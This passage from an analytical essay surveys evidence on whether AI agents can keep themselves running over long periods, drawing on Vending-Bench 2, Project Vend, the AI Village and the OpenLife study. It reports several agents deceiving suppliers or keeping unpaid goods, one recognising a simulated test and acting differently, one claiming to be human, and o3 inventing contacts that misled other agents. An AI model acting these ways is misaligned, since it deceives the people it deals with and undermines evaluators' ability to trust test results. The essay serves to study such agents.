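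Two other results support that conclusion better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, when its input had stopped growing. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one, and deteriorated even with a window of 10,000 tokens. Lost information could still have contributed, since an agent's notes can decay while its input stays the same length.

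### The second version and its scores

A run of Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. In the first version, every model, on average, eventually stopped selling. Better models probably explain much of the change, but the second version also has better tools for notes and reminders, and clearer instructions about scoring.

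By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515. In mid-November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead with $16,484. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so the best model earns roughly a quarter of that. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 figure, and nobody has shown that a person would achieve it.

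These balances measure commercial skill more than upkeep. The simulation keeps the agent's host, tools and memory store working, so the agent never has to repair its own software. It does have to handle drift, such as a trusted supplier closing, but a model can also earn more by negotiating harder or cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

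Some models also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and it remembered details from the original paper, 新智元 reports. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed only small orders, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to caution. An agent may handle a fault it suspects is staged differently from a real fault, which limits what any simulated year can show.

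### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also had agents run real shops. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

The second phase, described in a December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the researchers had also changed the scaffold so that the agent could see what it had paid for each item, browse supplier websites, keep customer records and set itself reminders. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

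These additions support the coding view because they are all ordinary software or written instructions, but people worked out what was missing and supplied it. Having another agent supervise worked less well. The researchers appointed a second copy of Claude as chief executive, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model, a weakness that a standby copy would also have.

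Staff caught several other mistakes. One employee pointed out that a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price would be illegal in the United States. Another told the agent that it had no authority to hire a security guard and that its offer was below the minimum wage. The agents also needed people to approve purchases, deliver goods and stock the shelves. In a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agents started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

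Most of these mistakes happened because the agents were too easily persuaded or didn't know a law. Better coding would have prevented few of them, and most weren't failures of upkeep either. Needing someone to carry boxes doesn't count against an agent's upkeep, because the agent still notices what is needed and arranges for it to be done. For example, at the seven office vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents could ask the company's staff to help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

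### Nine months in the AI Village

The AI Village gives each agent a computer, internet access and memory that persists between assignments. From April to December 2025, it hosted 19 models and set them 16 goals, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* It ran for two hours each weekday at first and later for four, so those nine months included far less than nine months of operation. The Village has since extended its daily run to eight hours, but the agents still stop overnight and at weekends.

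The clearest failure of diagnosis involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in an online shop. It kept clicking the wrong place but concluded that the system was broken. It recorded the supposed bugs in its memory, which led it to treat later misclicks as bugs too. It eventually published a plea for help, and the organisers had to intervene. Better coding might have let the agent use a programming interface instead of the mouse, but it would first have had to consider that its own clicks were the problem.

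Tekofsky can't tell whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief, because the Village has only one copy of each model. Beliefs also spread between agents. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents believed it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. The organisers removed o3 after months of similar incidents.

The Village's records seldom separate upkeep from assigned work. One exception is a November 2025 entry on the project's website about the agents' 11-day attempt to create a popular daily puzzle game. AI Digest, the group behind the Village, reports there that most of that time went on deployment bugs and login problems, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the entry and it carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. If the entry is accurate, the agents spent more effort getting the software to run and keeping access to accounts than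 promoting the game. Better coding would have helped with the deployment bugs, but perhaps not with the login problems.

### Twelve weeks on a budget

The six agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the kind of long-running agent that needs upkeep. They ran for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026, with no assigned task. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model running locally. Each had to pay for its model calls from a limited budget.

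Early on, the scaffold woke an agent every five minutes, even at night, and each wake-up cost a few cents. Most of the agent's daily budget was spent on wake-ups after which it simply went back to sleep. A check that the agent was running would not have detected the problem. The researchers fixed it by lengthening the interval, and they later let the agents set it themselves. The fix changed only one number, so it depended on someone noticing the waste and having permission to change the setting, rather than on coding ability.

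People also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. A seventh agent applied changes to code and configuration under human oversight. OpenLife therefore had an agent that could program throughout the run, but it still relied on people. It isn't clear how much of their help was technically necessary. The researchers may have supervised code changes out of caution, and some obstacles, such as phone verification, exist to keep automated programs out.

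The agents did improve some of their own defences. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. In response, the agents began a kind of preventive maintenance, recording how much they trusted each contact and checking results instead of relying on what others claimed.

Money was a more persistent problem. Each agent was to run until it had spent an initial $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned for itself was $5, equal to a third of the daily allowance, when a stranger bought a book of its essays around day 85. But most agents have a sponsor, so an agent that doesn't earn a living isn't necessarily failing at upkeep.

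Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model which can solve a problem given to it as a task is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that affect its own survival. This is one of the most direct statements of the separate-skill view from people who have run such agents. Their proposed remedy, which is closer to the coding view, is an upper layer of software that identifies what needs doing and passes concrete tasks to the part already good at solving them.

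The conclusion rests on observation, because the researchers didn't test the agents on the same problems with and without a description. They also added new tools and processes during the run, so an improvement in an agent's behaviour could have come from the scaffold. Their activity charts leave out an outage, even though who noticed it and how long the repair took would be especially useful evidence about upkeep.

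### Whether agents can yet operate alone for long

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published that February, judged that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. In OpenLife, which began the following month, agents stayed active for about twelve weeks, but they relied on human repairs and an outside allowance, so they don't contradict that judgment. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments is also consistent with it, though a rogue deployment would have to survive opposition, which is a harder test than staying active.

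The later Vending-Bench results weaken one reason for accepting the judgment. The best models no longer lose track of a simple business over a simulated year, so incoherence alone may not stop them from operating for a long time. But METR had already observed that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. The judgment still fits the real runs, but none of the OpenLife agents used the models released that autumn, so those runs can't show whether it holds for the newest models.

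### Progress across model generations

On the coding view, long runs should improve as models become more capable, without special training in upkeep. The Village offers some support, because old and new models worked there at the same time with the same general scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8. Opus also made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with Sonnet's 8. GPT-5.2 hasn't invented resources or abandoned its goals for spreadsheets as o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro carries on after setbacks that made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up.

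Vending-Bench 2 shows a similar trend over a longer period. The best balance has risen nearly linearly, by about $822 a month, and at that rate would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Coding horizons, by contrast, double every few months. This difference doesn't show that long-run ability is improving more slowly than coding, because dollars can't be converted into task horizons and a simulated vending machine has a limited number of customers.

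Coding scores predict the balances poorly among models of similar age. The coding scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tests models in coding scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code.

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 67 | $11,182 |
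| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | $9,619 |

Fable 5.1 has the best coding score but the lowest balance. It is also five points ahead of Astra on Artificial Analysis' broader index of intelligence, so general capability doesn't predict the order of the balances any better. Astra made 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol with a coding score only two points higher, so between those two models earnings rose more than coding scores instead of lagging behind them. But all four models have similar coding scores, and a wider range would probably show a stronger relationship.

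Newer models don't always do better, either. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, although it is one of the two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE. With only five or six runs per model, a difference of that size could be chance. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is much too large to be chance, but it may reflect caution or weak bargaining, neither of which would matter much on the university group's server.

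The more relevant measure would be how often people had to step in. If someone ran older and newer models for several weeks each in the same unchanging scaffold and logged every human repair, how far the number of repairs fell would show whether upkeep was keeping pace with coding. The shops, the Village and OpenLife all changed their tools during their runs, and none has published such a count.
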